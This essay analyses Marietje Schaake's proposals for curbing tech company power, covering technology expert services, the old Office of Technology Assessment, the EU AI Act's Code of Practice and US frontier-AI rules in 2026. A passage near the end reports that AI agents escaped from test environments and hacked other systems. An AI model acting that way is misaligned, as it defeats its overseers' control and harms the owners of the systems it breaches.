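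Governments can credibly threaten to exclude a company only when they have an alternative to buy. European governments have begun to develop alternatives, partly because the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email after President Trump sanctioned the court in 2025. Lawfare reports that a proposed EU open-source strategy would fund the development of open-source software and change procurement rules to favor it. Schaake told Albergotti that governments should use their purchasing power to create markets for public-interest alternatives.

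### The technology expert service

Good contract terms are of little use to an agency that has lost the expertise to tell whether a supplier has met them. Schaake's example is the Dutch tax authority, and she told Futurepolis that she did not expect its IT overhaul to be finished even in the estimated six years. A government in that position can hardly threaten to change suppliers.

Schaake proposes a technology expert service for lawmakers, modelled on the European Parliament's legal service. She told McKinsey that in her ten years in the Parliament, no proposal or amendment went forward without passing through the legal service. Its lawyers worked for members of every party, looking for ways to make a draft legally sound and for gaps that opponents of the law could exploit. Technology experts would do the same for the technical side of a draft and explain how members might solve a particular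 problem.

Schaake told Hendrix that lawmakers will not see why spyware needs regulating if they don't know that it can infect a phone without a click and then turn on its microphone. Without independent experts, lawmakers hear about such products mainly from lobbyists. She also thinks one specialized committee would not be enough, because technology affects health care, education, transport and everything else a parliament deals with.

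Zingales's worry about captured agencies applies less to this service than to the board that would review products before release, because the service would only advise elected members, who would still decide. But its advice would be less certain than a lawyer's, because there are no statutes or earlier judgments to consult about what a new technology will do to society. The service would have to tell members where experts disagree.

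### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had a similar body for more than two decades. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly because members felt that the executive branch had more expertise than they did. The office was meant to give early warning of a technology's probable benefits and harms. It produced about 750 reports and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and set out policy options without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work.

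The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how long the office took to earn trust. In its early years board members had their own aides working inside it, and the board's Republican vice chair resigned. The board later stopped interfering in hiring, and in 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense.

Congress nevertheless stopped funding the office in 1995, as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. The office had a budget of about $21 million that year. Critics said that its reports took too long, that some were biased and that other agencies could do the work. The Federation of American Scientists says the office closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

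Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million for the office, but the final budget left the money out. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up its own technology team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. Harvard's Ash Center announced a proposal by two policy specialists, Graves and Schuman, to add a small Technology Assessment Service that would look further ahead.

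In the latest attempt, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill in October 2026 to create a Congressional Office of Technology. One sponsor, Sean Casten, says in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026) that he can judge energy technologies himself but not cybersecurity or gene drives. According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks. Earlier bills did not advance, and this one specifies no funding and must pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

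The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slow reports and brings the office closer to the service Schaake describes. The staffing plan is less reassuring because scientists and engineers could come from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. A technology company's employee might advise Congress on a bill and then return to the company. An office meant to counter lobbyists would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

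The bill also leaves it to members to ask for advice, as the old office's rules largely did. The European Parliament's legal service avoids this problem because every draft goes through it. Congress could require a technical review in the same way, but if technology affects almost every subject, as Schaake says, the office would have to read almost every bill. The most recent funding request of $6 million would pay for a few dozen people at most.

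## What the remedies would require of frontier AI developers

Nearly all of Schaake's remedies would apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. She worries about them partly because the industry behind them had already gained power without rules. She told Project Syndicate that technology companies had amassed unprecedented data, computing power, capital and talent. In the Brookings podcast *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake*, Radsch and Schaake (2025) discussed how the largest companies can now use their data to train AI models.

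The models are also unpredictable. Schaake told Stanford HAI that their behavior surprises the companies' own engineers, and she told Albergotti that their release was "one live experiment without many guardrails". If a developer doesn't fully know what its model can do, requiring it to publish what it knows is not enough. Somebody also has to test the model. In early 2025 she told the Danish magazine FARSIGHT that rules should cover short-term risks, such as discrimination and disinformation, as well as long-term ones like "breakaway AI systems".

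### Systemically important technology companies

Schaake wants governments to identify systemically important technology companies and regulate them more strictly, as they do the largest banks. She told McKinsey that people depend so much on some of these companies that they have become too big to fail.

Since 2011, an international board of financial regulators has published a yearly list of the banks whose collapse would do the most damage. Those banks must hold extra capital against losses and plan how they could close without a public rescue. Futurepolis mentions the equivalent for technology companies in one line and names no duties. Oxford Law Blogs' *Systemically Important Technology* (2022) outlines an academic plan that is more specific about how to choose the companies. Regulators would consider a company's size, its connections to other companies, its complexity and how easily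 customers could replace it. A council of technology regulators would meet regularly to look for risks across the industry. The full article, *Systemically Important Technology*, argues that the financial rules proved effective during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Extra capital would help a technology company survive a bad year but would not keep a service running through a software failure. More useful duties would be to maintain tested backup systems, give long notice before ending a service and have a plan for moving customers to a competitor. By these criteria, the large cloud providers are the clearest candidates. A hospital that uses an AI model to draft letters might switch to another model within weeks, while moving its patient records to another cloud could take years. The EU already has a limited version of this. In November 2025, its financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers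 that they now oversee because banks rely on them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Official designation has drawbacks. Investors may assume the government will rescue any company on the list, which lets that company borrow more cheaply and take more risks. Companies also fight designation. The insurer MetLife persuaded an American court to cancel its designation in 2016.

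The EU's AI Act uses the similar phrase "systemic risk" for a different problem. It means the large-scale harm that a highly capable model could cause, whereas Schaake's proposal addresses the danger that an important company stops working. A small company could build a highly capable model without being systemically important.

### Principles, discretion and regular reviews

Schaake proposes technology-neutral laws, which state principles and leave enforcers to apply them. Such laws would suit AI because it changes so quickly. Legislators would hold scheduled reviews to check whether each law still served its purpose. She told Futurepolis that they might find the law was hurting small companies too much, or that the largest ones were repeatedly challenging decisions in court.

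The Futurepolis interviewer raised the AI Act as an example of a law that technology had overtaken, because its first draft did not cover generative AI. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the member states and the Parliament had to add rules for general-purpose models in a hurry. Schaake answered that EU legislation in general puts too much emphasis "on the technology and how it works" and too little on enforcement.

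Those late additions are closer than the rest of the Act to what Schaake wants. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leave the methods to a code that officials can update without a new law. The main exception is a numerical threshold: the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Legislators chose that threshold when only a handful of models exceeded it.

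Discretion also makes it easier to treat a powerful company leniently. Officials visibly break a precise rule when they ignore it, but they can defend a generous reading of a principle as a matter of judgment. Schaake gave Radsch a reason to worry about this when she said that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had urged a commissioner not to talk about a competition case against Google. Schaake also called for "absolute clarity that laws that are adopted will be enforced". Enforcers could come closer to that if they had to publish their reasons whenever they closed a case without acting.

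### How the Code of Practice came about

Schaake had a chance to work on such rules herself. In September 2024, the month her book came out, the Commission named her chair of the working group on how developers of models with systemic risk should manage and govern those risks internally. Two other groups worked on risk assessment and technical safeguards, and the work of all three became the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice.

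Nobody can confidently attribute a particular clause to Schaake. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments commented in four rounds. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, more than two months late.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act. It has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Schaake told Radsch that American companies had committed to the Code because they have customers in Europe, and that obeying local law is normal "whether you're selling toys or selling AI".

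### What a developer does before and after release

The recitals that open the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* guide how to read its commitments. Under one of them, the precautionary principle has a role where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and developers should then consider where the technology is heading when they identify risks. This does not go as far as Schaake's book, in which missing research could keep a product off the market.

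Signatories must first write a framework for managing risk. A company must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this category, and at least two weeks before release. In it, the company must state what level of risk it considers acceptable, who inside the company is responsible, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger.

The company then assesses the model itself before release. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

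A developer whose model might help somebody make a biological weapon has to define levels of danger that it can measure. At the lowest level, a model might explain published biology; at the next, help a trained biologist repair a failed experiment; and at the highest, guide a beginner through the whole process. If tests put the new model just below the middle level, the developer must allow a safety margin, because tests can miss what a model is able to do, and may have to act as if the model had reached that level. It could add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and would then repeat the assessment. It may go ahead only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

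Independent evaluators must normally test the model before release as well. The company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception for similar models applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

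The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### The developer judges first

Schaake's release procedure would give the first decision to an independent board, whereas under the Code the developer decides whether its own model is safe enough. Schaake rejects this kind of self-assessment with a Dutch saying, "The butcher should not test his own meat" (p. 185, as quoted by GCN Press).

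The timetable leaves public officials little opportunity to object. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the framework within five business days of the company finalizing it. For a company's first model, the framework could arrive one week before release. The report on the model, including the company's reasons for considering it safe, is due by the day of release, though the company can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. The public may see only summaries of these documents.

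The AI Act makes developers responsible for assessing systemic risk, and the people drafting a voluntary code could not replace that with a licensing board. They could only make the developer's judgment harder to abuse, through the safety margin, the outside tests and the duty to justify each decision to the AI Office. The code's reliance on that judgment therefore doesn't mean that Schaake changed her mind.

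There is also a practical case for letting the developer go first, since it has the model, the computers and most of the people who know how to test it. A public board would need similar expertise or would have to trust the company's results. But a company racing its competitors has a commercial reason to define the danger levels so that its next model falls just below the level that would delay it. Outside evaluators can catch a bad test result more easily than a poorly defined danger level.

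The Code also addresses only part of what Schaake calls the tech coup. She told Hendrix that very few EU measures deal directly with companies' power. A developer could follow every commitment in the Safety and Security chapter and become more powerful, because safer models are easier to sell to governments.

### What the chairs asked of the Commission

When the Commission published the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups issued a joint statement on what else the Commission needed to do. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider thresholds based on what a model can do, and give companies a quick way to show that a model does not belong in the category.

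The more companies the rules cover, the less closely officials can supervise each one. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. A safety unit of that size could assign ten people to each of 10 companies, but only one to each of 100. Schaake had told Hendrix in 2024 that hiring for the office was "a bit of a rocky road", partly because of pay. The chairs held up as a model Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government salaries, hiring quickly and sending recruiters to California.

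They also asked for a foresight unit, because the office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that no one was responsible for following the latest AI research. Their other requests included a confidential channel for whistleblowers and regular updates to the Code, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. The chairs could only recommend these measures, but their statement comes closer to Schaake's book than the Code does because it asks for public expertise, money for enforcement and scheduled reviews.

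### The rules in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the new powers. In the United States, binding duties come mainly from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audit requirement in Illinois. At the federal level, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported its first deadlines in December. Schaake published her remedies before any American measures existed, so the matches in the last column are an inference.

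| Rule | What developers owe | Legal force | Closest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Risk assessment before release; incident reports | Binding; the Commission can test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Broad principles with strong enforcement |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Binding | Transparency |
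| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Binding; fines up to $1 million for a first violation | Transparency |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | Binding | Independent checks |
| US access framework, ordered in June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary | Review before release |
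| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary | Independent checks |

*EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, sees the United States reaching the same protections through courts and state law. That is a fair description of the transparency rules, but the Commission's power to take a model off the market goes further than the state duties in the table, which concern disclosure, reporting and audits. Schaake's procedure would require an independent public board to approve a model before release, which none of the six measures does.

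Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how such incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and whether regulators have enough resources. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers these tests. If they are right, the Code's commitments on risks during development would depend largely on the companies' goodwill.

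### The June 2026 export order

The American access framework is voluntary, but the government showed in June 2026 that it could force a developer to withdraw a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order targeted access by foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that users outside the United States lost access without notice and that the order cited national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the government's interventions together amount to licensing in practice.

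The order resembles what Schaake asked for, because a government overruled a powerful company. She gave the interviews cited here before it was issued, so judging it by her standards requires inference, but those standards are fairly clear. She told Albergotti that democratic governments should reassert themselves and "also make sure there are checks on them". In an October 2025 interview with Radsch, she criticized Trump for intervening personally in American companies, taking stakes in them and forcing a sale to a friend. She contrasted the EU's explicit laws on online speech with American control through "pressure and intimidation".

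These standards allow for a pause. Schaake's own precautionary procedure could also keep a model off the market, and officials may sometimes have to act within hours. But the US order is less accountable than a Commission restriction would be. When the Commission restricts a model, it acts under a published law, and the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. US export-control law exempts most such orders from ordinary judicial review, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about its access framework. The Europeans who lost access also can't hold the president responsible by voting, as Americans can.

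The episode also strengthened Schaake's earlier argument about dependence. She had warned Radsch that American technology had become a risk for Europe because US government decisions, sanctions or a chief executive's choice could affect it. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) report in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that Europeans almost unanimously read the June order as a wake-up call. Schaake has since told Ortega (2026), in *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos*, that AI endangers democracies as we know them.

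Schaake made her most concrete demands in the conversation with Radsch. She wanted much larger European investment, new criteria for government contracts, and grounds for canceling existing ones. She also insisted that the EU enforce its technology laws "no matter who is pushing back". These demands depend on one another. The Commission can order an American model off the European market, but until Europe has a comparable alternative, the order would hurt many of the same users who lost access in June.
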